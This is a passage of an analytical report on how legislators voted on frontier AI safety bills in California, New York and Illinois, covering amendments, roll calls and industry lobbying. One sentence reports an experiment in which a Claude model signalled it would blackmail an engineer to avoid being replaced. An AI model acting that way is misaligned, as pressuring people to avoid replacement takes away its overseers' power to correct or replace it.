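After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group's final report, published in June 2025, endorsed no particular bill but made three recommendations that SB 53 follows: that developers disclose their risks and safety practices, that developers be required to report incidents and the public be able to report them voluntarily, and that whistleblower protections cover reports of danger even when no existing law is broken.

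Wiener didn't follow all of the report's advice. The group had emphasised independent evaluation, but the final bill doesn't require audits. The group had also cautioned against using company size to decide which developers to cover, because small firms can build risky models, but SB 53 uses a revenue threshold. Still, a legislator could now justify supporting a frontier AI bill by citing advice from the governor's own experts, which nobody could have done in 2024.

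### How the bill changed between the Senate's two votes

In May the Senate passed a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute. FastDemocracy's *SB 53* (2025) shows that the bill's title was still "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers" in early July. The disclosure duties were added in the Assembly, after the working group had reported.

| | May | July | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | None | Testing and other practices in "specific detail" | Description of the developer's approach |
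| Outside audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Incident reports | None | To the Attorney General | To the Office of Emergency Services, for fewer kinds of incident |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | No such duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty for breaking them | No such duties | $10 million | $1 million |

Successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that the audit requirement was removed after the Assembly Appropriations Committee released the bill from its Suspense File on 29 August. Most of the other cuts followed on 5 September. Neither chamber held a floor vote on the July version.

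LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) gives the totals for each stage:

| Date (2025) | Vote | Aye | No | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Senate Governmental Organization | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 April | Senate Judiciary | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 23 May | Senate Appropriations | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 28 May | **Senate floor** | 37 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 July | Assembly Judiciary | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 July | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection | 10 | 0 | 5 |
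| 29 August | Assembly Appropriations | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 11 September | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 September | **Assembly floor** | 59 | 7 | 14 |
| 13 September | **Senate floor, concurrence** | 29 | 8 | 3 |

The simplest explanation for the Senate's shift from 37–0 in May to 29–8 in September is that the bill's text changed. The May version did not require developers to disclose anything about catastrophic risk. The September version was further from current law, and the midpoint rule predicts that some members with low ideal points would stop supporting it. SB 1047 lost senators even as its text got weaker, so fixed preferences explain the Senate's votes on SB 53 better than its votes on SB 1047.

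LegiScan doesn't name the eight senators who voted no in September, but at least five of them must have switched from aye, because only three senators, all Democrats, had not voted for the bill in May. All eight were probably Republicans, since every no vote in the Assembly came from a Republican. If so, all eight switched, because all ten Republican senators voted aye in May. Party may have mattered as much as the bill's text. Wiener's unrelated bill on public transit funding also passed 29–8 on 13 September, according to the California State Senate's summary, which is roughly the result a party-line vote would produce in a chamber of 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans.

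Becker, the Silicon Valley Democrat who turned against SB 1047, voted for SB 53 in May. So did the six Republican senators who had opposed SB 1047 in August 2024 and were still in office. The May text required so little of developers that these seven votes don't show new support for restraining them. The September totals don't show how Becker voted on the version that became law.

### The Assembly vote

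The official Assembly vote, recorded in the chamber's journal, was 59–7. Some accounts give it as 45–7, a figure that appears in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), which Senate staff prepared before the roll call was available. The bill needed 41 ayes, so it already had enough support when the last 14 members voted aye. No member added a late no vote, whereas the late votes on SB 1047 included at least seven noes.

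| | Aye | No | No vote recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 Democrats on SB 1047 | 46 (74%) | 7 (11%) | 9 (15%) |
| 60 Democrats on SB 53 | 55 (92%) | 0 | 5 (8%) |
| 17 Republicans on SB 1047 | 2 (12%) | 9 (53%) | 6 (35%) |
| 20 Republicans on SB 53 | 4 (20%) | 7 (35%) | 9 (45%) |

Democrats vote aye about 95% of the time, and all but five of the 60 did so on SB 53, so a Democrat's aye is weak evidence that the member wanted even this much restraint. The same calculation as for SB 1047 gives a likelihood ratio of at most 30/25, or 1.2. An aye would therefore raise a 50% probability that the member wanted it to at most 55%, compared with 65% for SB 1047.

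The four Republicans who voted for SB 53 were Diane Dixon, Jeff Gonzalez, Natasha Johnson and Kate Sanchez. Their votes are more interesting because Republicans still voted aye far less often than their usual rate of about 67%.

### Members who voted on both bills

The comparison below covers the 55 people who were in the Assembly for both floor votes. It excludes newcomers and members who moved to the Senate.

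| Vote on SB 1047 | Members | Aye on SB 53 | No on SB 53 | No vote recorded on SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aye | 34 | 31 | 0 | 3 |
| No | 12 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| No vote recorded | 9 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

Nine members who had not voted for SB 1047 voted for SB 53, and three moved the other way. Five of the nine had voted no on SB 1047: the Democrats Jacqui Irwin, Cottie Petrie-Norris and Avelino Valencia, and the Republicans Dixon and Sanchez. The other four, Democrats Tasha Boerner, Stephanie Nguyen, Sharon Quirk-Silva and Liz Ortega, had no vote recorded in 2024. Ortega's aye shouldn't count as a change of mind, because she was on sick leave at the time of the earlier vote.

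The three members who went from aye to no vote recorded were Jesse Gabriel, Tina McKinnor and James Ramos. McKinnor probably missed the vote because of timing. She had voted for SB 53 in committee the day before, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025), and she also missed the vote immediately after SB 53. All 14 members with no vote recorded on SB 53, including these three, voted on a bill two items later, so none had gone home. But some may have stepped out, since it was close to midnight near the end of the session.

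Corey Jackson's missing votes are harder to explain that way. He had no vote recorded on either bill, but he voted on the item right after SB 53. At his usual abstention rate of about 2.5%, he would miss any two given votes by chance about once in 1,600 times, if the two were independent. He probably had reservations about both bills, or about voting against them.

Five members voted no on SB 1047 and aye on SB 53, and those two votes together put an upper limit on how much restraint they want. California had no frontier AI law at either vote, so the status quo was roughly the same. If SB 53 sits at 2 and SB 1047 at 5 on the illustrative scale from 0 to 10, a member who sincerely voted this way has an ideal point between 1 and 2.5. The two votes set no upper limit for the 31 members who voted aye both times.

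For the three Democrats in this group, the upper limit is more reliable than the lower one, because a Democrat's no is much stronger evidence than an aye. The lower limit is more reliable for the Republicans Dixon and Sanchez, because 16 of the other 18 Republicans did not vote for the bill. Dixon's record is especially consistent, as Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) shows that she declined to vote on the stronger bill in committee and then opposed it on the floor, and in 2025 she supported SB 53 at both stages.

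Weakening the proposal seems to have won over Democrats much more than Republicans. Eight Democrats who attended in 2024 but did not vote for SB 1047 were still in the Assembly for SB 53, and six of them voted for it. Of the 12 Republicans who were there for both bills, only Dixon and Sanchez voted for SB 53. Another four Republicans voted no on SB 1047 and had no vote recorded on SB 53, while Josh Hoover and Greg Wallis voted no both times.

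### What else had changed

The two bills had the same author, chamber and subject, so neither loyalty to Wiener nor general support for AI regulation can easily explain why members treated them differently. But both the text and the industry's position changed between the two bills.

More than 150 organisations had registered opposition to SB 1047 by its final votes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed nine opponents of SB 53, and four of those said they would drop their opposition if Wiener amended the bill further. Most of SB 1047's opponents were start-ups, and SB 53's main duties would not apply to them.

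Anthropic, which had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, supported SB 53. It wrote that the bill avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before and would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did. A member who accepted this could vote aye expecting the largest companies to change very little. Anthropic also gave a real reason to support the bill, which was that without a legal requirement, competition might push companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. OpenAI and Meta, which had both opposed SB 1047, appear on neither the committee's list of supporters nor its list of opponents. This doesn't prove they were neutral, since companies can also lobby through trade associations.

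The trade associations remained critical. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association jointly asked for changes, including 60 days to fix violations before facing a penalty. They also objected that the revenue threshold would exempt small developers of dangerous models, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with powerful models. Taken at face value, this was a request to cover more developers. The committee's staff noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the September amendments.

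Newsom's involvement gave Democrats another reason to support the bill. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) quotes Wiener thanking Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". Democrats were therefore voting on a bill their governor's office had helped shape. This fits the party pattern among the switchers, but a weaker bill would also win over Democrats first if most Republicans' ideal points were too low for them to support either bill.

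Legislators may also have become more worried about AI. The 2025 committee analysis described new experiments, including one in which a Claude model signalled that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Growing concern would have raised support for a bill of any strength, so some members who switched might also have voted for SB 1047 if it had returned in 2025. Only another vote on a bill of similar strength could have tested this. A vote on the July version of SB 53, which included audits, would have been a partial test, but the audits were removed before the bill reached the floor.

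## New York's RAISE Act

Both chambers of New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025, three months before California's final votes on SB 53. Two Democrats, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, sponsored it. Like SB 1047, the bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, yet only one senator voted against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after the legislature agreed to weaken it, and both chambers passed the weaker version in early 2026.

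### What the bill required

The text that both chambers passed covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). A frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. A smaller model trained on a frontier model's outputs, a technique called distillation, also counted if its developer had spent more than $5 million on computing to train it. The text exempted universities doing academic research.

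"Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The model had to cause or materially enable the harm either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. SB 1047 had also listed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which the RAISE Act covered only if the model acted by itself.

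Before deploying a frontier model, a developer had to adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would reduce the risk of critical harm, protect the model from theft, and test for dangers such as the model evading human control. The developer had to publish the protocol with sensitive parts removed, keep its test results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put "appropriate safeguards" in place.

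The bill would have barred the developer from deploying the model if doing so would still create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would also have covered the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and complying with the law.

Developers also had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model or the failure of its safety controls, if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. The Attorney General could sue for penalties and court orders.

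| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safeguards before training | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audits | From 2026 | No | No |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 10% of the cost of training computing | $1 million | $10 million |
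| Maximum penalty for later violations | 30% of that cost | $1 million | $30 million |

The ban on release is the main duty that New York's legislature approved but SB 53 does not impose. It makes the RAISE Act one of the strictest frontier AI bills to pass both chambers of an American legislature, though SB 1047 was stricter.

*New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, calls the RAISE Act "primarily a transparency bill" and describes its ban on releasing models as covering those the developer determines to be too risky. But under the bill's text, the developer's judgment wouldn't be final. The developer would judge the risk first, because it wouldn't need permission to release a model, but the Attorney General could sue it for judging wrongly.

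### Cuts before the floor votes

Plural Policy's *S 6953* dates the last amendments to 9 June, three days before the vote. The version that the New York State Senate had printed on 3 June went further in several ways:

- An outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and the developer would have had to publish the auditor's report.
- Developers could not have punished employees for reporting a serious danger.
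- A company training its first frontier model would have needed a safety protocol before it started.
- Developers could not have used contracts to shift their liability to customers, and courts could have looked past corporate structures set up to avoid it.

The amendments also made developers less responsible for what other people did with their models. In the 3 June version, it was enough that the developer's activities made a harm "substantially easier or more likely". The final version required those activities to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the harm to be foreseeable and reasonably preventable.

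The audits had drawn objections about their cost and effectiveness, according to MultiState. Bores said labour law already covered most, if not all, of what the whistleblower section did. Both provisions were removed before either chamber voted, so a vote for the bill doesn't show support for them.

After the RAISE Act passed, O'Donnell Solutions' *Monday Morning Memo* (2025), a newsletter on Albany politics, told readers that the bill protected whistleblowers, which was no longer true. Some legislators may also have had an outdated idea of what they were voting for.

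### The Senate's one speech

The New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), the official transcript for 12 June, records no debate on the RAISE Act. When senators want to debate a bill, one of them asks to "lay it aside" for later. Anthony Palumbo, a Republican, did this with two prison bills that afternoon, but no one did so with the RAISE Act, which Palumbo and another Republican, George Borrello, were cosponsoring.

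Gounardes gave the only speech, explaining his vote after the secretary had called the roll. He said that AI companies had no duty to prepare a safety plan, that some of their own chief executives wanted one, and that the bill was "a significant first step". He also spoke of the need for a plan to shut down a model, which the bill did not require, but never mentioned the bill's ban on releasing dangerous models. New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), his press statement that day, likewise presented the bill as requiring a safety plan and compared it to seatbelts and airbags.

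A senator who relied on this description would have placed the bill about where SB 53 ended up. Suppose SB 53 sits at 2 on the illustrative scale and the RAISE Act at 4. A sincere aye then shows an ideal point above 2 if the senator knew about the ban, but only above 1 if the senator thought the bill just required a plan.

The vote on the RAISE Act was 58–1. Jeremy Cooney, a Democrat from Rochester, cast the only vote against it. He gave no reason, though he explained his votes on two other bills soon afterwards. Every Republican who voted on the act voted for it.

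Those Republicans were willing to oppose other bills. Later that day, 21 of them and four Democrats voted against a bill to end free gas connections for new customers. The bill passed 34–25 after a long debate. One of the 21, Mark Walczyk, then questioned Gounardes about another of his AI bills, which required hidden labels on AI-generated images, audio and video. Walczyk, who had asked nothing about the RAISE Act, asked whether this one would discourage AI businesses from coming to New York and how it would treat livestreams and photo filters.

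This suggests that no Republican senator strongly objected to the bill as they understood it. In California, eight of the nine Republican senators had voted against SB 1047's final text. The two bills shared the same central ban, so the difference may be due more to how much attention each had received. Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations* reported that an industry coalition opposed the RAISE Act before the vote, even though Bores said he had made it narrower and simpler than SB 1047. But MultiState expected the heaviest lobbying to come after the vote, while Hochul was deciding whether to sign the bill.

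### How often New York's legislators vote no

A bill that reaches the floor in Albany almost always passes. According to the New York Public Interest Research Group's *2013 Session Analysis* (2013), the Assembly had passed 12,579 bills since 2004, when a measure sponsored by one of its Democrats last lost a vote. In the Senate, about 12,900 bills passed between 2005 and 2013 and 14 floor votes failed, or roughly one in 900. Nine of those failures came in 2009, when the parties were almost tied.

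More recent figures are similar. The blogger sirpthatch, in *Consenus in NY State Legislature*, counted four failures among 7,269 Assembly votes over about seven years, and one among 11,155 Senate votes. When the Senate rejected a bill in June 2018, it was the first such defeat since 2014 (Niedzwiadek, 2018).

Most bills also pass with very few noes. NYPIRG sorted the Senate's 2013 votes by the size of the opposition:

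| Noes | Share of Senate votes on bills, 2013 |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| 1 to 9 | 42% |
| 10 to 19 | 5% |
| 20 to 29 | 1% |

Near-unanimous votes were also common around the New York State Senate's vote on the RAISE Act. Of 45 other bills from the same stretch of that day's calendar in the Senate transcript, 17 passed 59–0, 16 passed 58–1, and only 12 drew two or more no votes. Several of the lone dissenters repeatedly opposed one type of bill. For example, Thomas O'Mara cast the only vote against five property tax exemptions, and Monica Martinez did the same on four changes to the alcohol law.

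Senators had little time to study what they were passing. NYPIRG's *Tale of the Tape* (2025) counts 1,000 Senate passages in June over seven scheduled session days, or more than 140 a day. The chamber's method of recording votes also favours ayes. The secretary reads out only the names of senators voting no, and just before the RAISE Act she corrected one result from 44–15 to 41–18 as more noes came in. Senators who were present seem to have counted as ayes unless they signalled otherwise. Ayes and noes totalled 59 on each of those 45 bills, so nobody withheld a vote as California's members do.

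A senator could also vote aye knowing that the bill might go no further. In 2025 the Senate passed 1,743 bills, but the Assembly passed only 856 of them. The Assembly hardly ever votes a bill down, so nearly all of the other 887 must have died there without a floor vote. One of them, an AI bill that the Senate passed on the same day as the RAISE Act, would have required independent audits of AI systems used for important decisions such as hiring. *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature* reports that it went to the Assembly's Rules Committee and never reached the floor.

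The senators passed both of these AI bills, and the Assembly's leaders chose one. That choice is better evidence of what the leaders wanted, or would tolerate, than the 58 aye votes are of what individual senators wanted.

### Why the Assembly's noes matter more

Most accounts give the Assembly's vote as 119–22. Plural Policy's *A 6453* shows that the bill left committee and reached the floor on the same day, so the Assembly was hurrying too. But 16% of those voting opposed it, compared with 2% in the Senate.

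The calculation used for California's bills gives a likelihood ratio of at most 1.04 for a senator's aye, which would raise a 50% probability that the senator wanted this kind of restraint to at most 51%. For an Assembly member's aye, the ratio is at most 1.45, which would raise a 50% probability to at most 59%.

Democrats held 103 of the Assembly's 150 seats, so at least 16 Republicans must have voted for the bill. If all 22 noes came from Republicans, which is likely but not certain, between 16 and 25 of the party's 47 members voted for it. A Democrat's aye would then add nothing to what could be inferred from the member's party. A Republican's vote would be much more informative, because Republicans split fairly evenly and can't all have been following the same cue.

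Even so, the RAISE Act met only somewhat more opposition than most New York bills. With 22 votes against, it got 84% support, while bills there usually pass with about 90%, by sirpthatch's estimate. New York's legislators can divide more sharply when an issue gets enough attention. A 2026 bill on data centres passed the Senate 44–16 and the Assembly 102–39, according to O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026).

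Forty-eight Assembly members, almost a third of the chamber, sponsored the bill. FastDemocracy's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* lists cosponsors from before the June amendments, when the text still required audits, and they include the Republicans Keith Brown and Michael Tannousis. Signing on takes little effort, and members often do it as a favour. But sponsorship is probably better evidence of support than an aye vote, because a member who doesn't care about a bill can leave their name off it but has to take a side in a floor vote.

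### The 2026 votes to weaken the law

New York's legislators know that the text they pass in June may not be final. MultiState estimates that Hochul has negotiated chapter amendments to about one in seven of the bills sent to her. According to NYPIRG's *Tale of the Tape* (2026), she signed 714 bills and vetoed 142 in 2025, a veto rate of about 17%. Together, these figures suggest about three bills in ten do not become law as passed.

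Members sometimes say openly that a bill they support will need to be amended later. On the day of the RAISE Act vote, Senator James Skoufis told the chamber that a bill on kratom, a herbal drug, probably had technical problems that a chapter amendment would need to fix, and he voted for it anyway. Members with doubts about the RAISE Act could have reasoned the same way.

The RAISE Act's chapter amendment, S8828, replaced the ban on release with a disclosure law much closer to SB 53. It passed the Senate on 28 January 2026 and the Assembly on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) gives the Senate vote as 58–1. That matches the 2025 result, so it may be a copying error, but a lopsided vote would be normal for a chapter amendment.

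Taken literally, ayes on both versions would place a member's ideal point between 2 and 3. In June 2025 the status quo was 0 and the bill was at 4, so a sincere aye shows an ideal point above 2. By January 2026 Hochul had signed the original bill, which was due to take effect in March, so the status quo was 4. The amendment would move it to about 2, so a sincere aye on the amendment shows an ideal point below 3. California's votes could not provide an upper limit for members who supported both of its bills.

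The upper limit is unreliable, though, because members were not choosing freely between the two texts in 2026. Legislative leaders had promised Hochul the amendment in return for her signature. MultiState notes that no law forces the legislature to keep such a promise, but no legislature has dared to break one. If it did, the governor would have good reason to veto future bills instead of negotiating over them. A senator who preferred the original ban could therefore vote to remove it to protect other bills that depended on this kind of bargain.

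The lower limit is also doubtful. A member who expected in June 2025 that Hochul would cut the bill back to about 2 was comparing 2 with 0, so an aye shows only that the member's ideal point was above 1. A member with no opinion about AI who followed the leadership would also have voted aye both times.

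## Illinois's SB 315: votes on a bill that leading AI companies supported

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The Senate had passed it 52–5 and the House 110–0. The act closely follows the California and New York laws but also requires yearly independent audits, a first for a US state AI law. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it regulates, supported it, so legislators could vote for rules on AI developers without opposing the best-known ones.

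### What the act requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds as SB 53: 10^26 computing operations for a frontier developer, plus $500 million in yearly revenue for a "large" one. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) divides the start dates into two waves:

| Duty | Who must comply | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | 1 January 2027 |
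| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger | All frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers; large ones also need an anonymous internal channel | 1 January 2027 |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a fee | Large developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | 1 January 2028 |
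| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large developers | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as large, if later |

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

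The auditor's main job is to check whether the developer has followed its own safety framework and the act's disclosure rules. As in California, the developer writes the framework and can later weaken it. The auditor can report a breach of the framework but is not required to judge whether the framework is strict enough or whether the model is safe to release.

The disclosure statement looks more like a licence, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing it. But the statement covers only ownership, addresses and contacts. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company that has to file. For most other violations, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

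### Sixteen days from text to passage

SB 315 began in January 2025 as a technical change to a lending law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. Its sponsor, the Democratic senator Mary Edly-Allen, filed an amendment with the AI text on 11 May 2026, and both chambers had passed the bill by 27 May. The totals come from LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026):

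| Date (2026) | Vote | Aye | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Senate Executive Committee, first amendment | 13 | 0 |
| 20 May | Senate Executive Committee, second amendment | 13 | 0 |
| 21 May | **Senate floor** | 52 | 5 |
| 26 May | House Executive Committee | 12 | 0 |
| 27 May | **House floor** | 110 | 0 |

Illinois legislators can also vote "present", which withholds support without opposing a bill, but nobody did in any of these votes. Edly-Allen filed the fourth and last amendment on the day of the Senate vote, so senators had at most a few hours to read the final text.

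Neither LegiScan nor CNHI's report on the Senate vote, *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, names the five senators who voted no. The CNHI report doesn't give their reasons, but it describes the doubts that senators heard in committee, which were mostly about the audits. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, said on 13 May that nothing in the text would stop his next-door neighbour from working as an auditor. Edly-Allen's later amendments set out who could do the job. The roll call in the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 315* (2026) shows that Curran voted for the second amendment, and he became a cosponsor a week later. If the five senators were Republicans, they were therefore not following their party's leader.

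Republicans hold 19 of the Senate's 59 seats and 40 of the House's 118, so at least 12 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives voted aye. Republican senators don't support every bill. On the same day as SB 315, the Senate passed another bill by only 34–21, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 343* (2026), and at least six of the eight Republican senators who cosponsored SB 315 voted against it. But unanimous votes aren't rare in the Illinois legislature. The Senate voted 54–0 on another bill that same day, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *House Bill No. 5551* (2026).

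The long list of cosponsors is weaker evidence of willingness to restrain AI developers than it seems. Seven of the eight Republican senators on the list added their names after the Senate had passed the bill, when doing so carried little risk. In the House, every cosponsor joined on the day of the floor vote.

### Supporters, objectors and "reverse federalism"

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill. Moore (2026) reported in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* that they had also hired lobbyists in Springfield and taken part in private talks on AI legislation. The two companies gave legislators prominent examples of developers willing to accept the act, though they do not represent the whole industry, and the act also covers others such as Meta.

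TechNet, a technology trade association, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, said that no American company was accredited to audit frontier models. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, said the leading AI companies' support suggested that they could comply, according to The Center Square's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026).

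Kudon also warned that start-ups would have to spend scarce money on compliance. This is a weak objection to the audits, which don't apply to companies with revenue below $500 million. He had a better point about companies that adapt other people's models, because the act counts the computing used to train the original model as well as any later training. A start-up that modifies a very large open model might have to publish reports and disclose incidents.

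OpenAI's broader case for the bill was what it calls "reverse federalism", a term quoted in MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The idea is that if several large states pass nearly identical laws, developers that offer the same models nationwide will follow those rules everywhere, creating something close to a national standard without Congress. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said the company ultimately wanted federal standards but that Illinois, California and New York were helping to create "a de facto nationwide approach".

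This account of how the companies will behave is plausible. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that all three laws apply to any developer whose models are available in those states. On the day of the House vote, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to fit all three.

The same reasoning is awkward for the companies, because a developer with one safety programme for the whole country has to satisfy the strictest state. Illinois's audits will therefore apply to developers based in California, which requires no audits. If the goal is for state laws to match, though, every extra duty is a defect, and Kudon made this complaint about the audits. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, had the opposite worry, that modest standards could become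 "locked in as the long-term norm". A legislator persuaded by reverse federalism might have voted aye for consistency, whatever level of restraint they preferred.

### What a yes shows when the companies agree

Nobody in the House voted no, so that vote doesn't help distinguish members who want restraint from those who don't. In the Senate, five members voted no. If half of the senators who voted did not want this much restraint, those who did were at most 1.2 times as likely to vote aye as those who didn't. An aye vote would then raise the probability that a senator wanted this much restraint from 50% to at most 55%.

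The companies' support probably pushes the true ratio closer to 1, because it gives reluctant members one less reason to vote no, and voting aye still lets them tell constituents that they acted on AI. Suppose that 99% of the members who want restraint vote for a bill that leading developers endorse, and so do 90% of the others. An aye vote then raises the probability that a member wants restraint from 50% to only 52%.

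Existing laws in other states also made it easier to vote for SB 315. California's law was already in force and New York's was due to start in January 2027, so the largest developers would have to do most of what SB 315 required whether or not it passed. If those laws are at 2 on the illustrative scale and SB 315 is at 2.5, a member who ideally wanted no rules would lose 2.5² − 2² = 2.25 in satisfaction if it passed, compared with 2.5² = 6.25 if no other state had acted. A request from party leaders or approval from the companies could more easily outweigh the smaller loss. Didech encouraged members to see the change as small. He told the House that the bill's provisions "closely mirror" the other two states' laws, as WAND's *AI regulation* reported, although he also mentioned the audits.

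If a member voted sincerely, however, comparing the bill with California's law raises the minimum ideal point that an aye implies. The midpoint between California's law, at 2, and the bill, at 2.5, is 2.25, so an aye would show that the member preferred more restraint than California's law imposes. If the member thought only about Illinois law, with a status quo of 0, an aye would show an ideal point above 1.25. The roll call doesn't show which comparison anyone had in mind.

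Company support can't fully explain the margin. New York's Senate passed the stricter RAISE Act 58–1 despite opposition from an industry coalition, and only 4 of 20 Republicans in California's Assembly voted for SB 53, which Anthropic supported. Each legislature's habits seem to matter at least as much.

### Did the companies move first?

The companies may instead have agreed because they expected legislators to act anyway. A company that would prefer no new law can still gain by supporting a mild one. Suppose a company's costs rise in proportion to a bill's strictness, and blocking SB 315, with a strictness of 2.5, might lead to a bill with a strictness of 5. Supporting SB 315 costs less if the company thinks the chance of the stricter bill is above 50%. If the companies agreed for this reason, their support is evidence that they took legislators' wish for restraint seriously.

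The timing fits this account. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and did not appear among SB 53's registered supporters. By the time it backed SB 315, two states had passed laws and Illinois legislators had held hearings on nearly four dozen AI bills. In a statement published by the Illinois Senate Democrats, Senator Bill Cunningham said the state "cannot afford to wait for Washington to act". But the timing also fits a simpler explanation: OpenAI had little left to lose once it had to comply with similar laws elsewhere.

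The audit requirement is better evidence that legislators had some leverage. Sponsors in California and New York had removed audits from their bills before the final floor votes. Illinois kept them despite the trade groups' objections, and the companies would probably have preferred a copy of California's text.

Still, the companies got concessions in return through the May amendments, which delayed the main duties from 2027 to 2028 and let developers protect confidential information during an audit. Those who asked for the amendments included Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project and Senate Republicans. Illinois's negotiators won a duty that California's and New York's had given up, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic openly opposed it.

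This is also evidence about a few people, mainly Edly-Allen, Didech and the chambers' leaders. Neither chamber held a recorded floor vote on the audits alone.

### The bills that did not reach the floor

Edly-Allen had introduced an earlier frontier bill, SB 3312, in February 2026, and ten other senators cosponsored it. The synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) includes safety frameworks, incident reports and a public computing cluster, but no audits. On 22 May, the day after the Senate passed SB 315, SB 3312 went back without a floor vote to the Assignments Committee, which controls when Senate bills move. SB 315 had made it redundant, so its failure doesn't indicate that senators opposed it.

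Another of Edly-Allen's bills, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), would have gone further than SB 315. It covered large chatbot providers as well as frontier developers, and required child protection plans and outside audits. Anthropic supported a similar House bill from Didech. Moore reports that Edly-Allen turned from SB3261 to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in negotiations.

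It isn't clear who set these red lines, though Anthropic probably didn't, since it supported the House bill. The red lines limited what the Senate could vote on. The main loss was protection for children using chatbots, which is a separate issue from catastrophic risk, so this doesn't show that negotiators refused stronger limits on frontier models. But the 162 legislators who voted aye on SB 315 never had to accept or reject the broader plan, so their votes don't show the most restraint they would support.

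Other states provide even less evidence. MultiState finds only a handful of frontier safety bills each session among the thousands of state AI bills it tracks, and its May 2026 map includes states where legislators had introduced such bills but not passed them. Connecticut adopted one part of the model, protecting whistleblowers at developers above the same thresholds. A bill may stall before reaching the floor because a committee chair opposes it, time runs out or, as with Edly-Allen's first bill, another bill's passage makes it unnecessary. Without a roll call, a count of votes can't distinguish these cases.

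Most state legislators have therefore never cast a floor vote on frontier AI. Those who have are concentrated in three states with Democratic majorities. Sponsors there had weakened or negotiated the bills before the votes, so the high rates of support are a poor guide to how legislators elsewhere would vote.

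## How governors answered large legislative majorities

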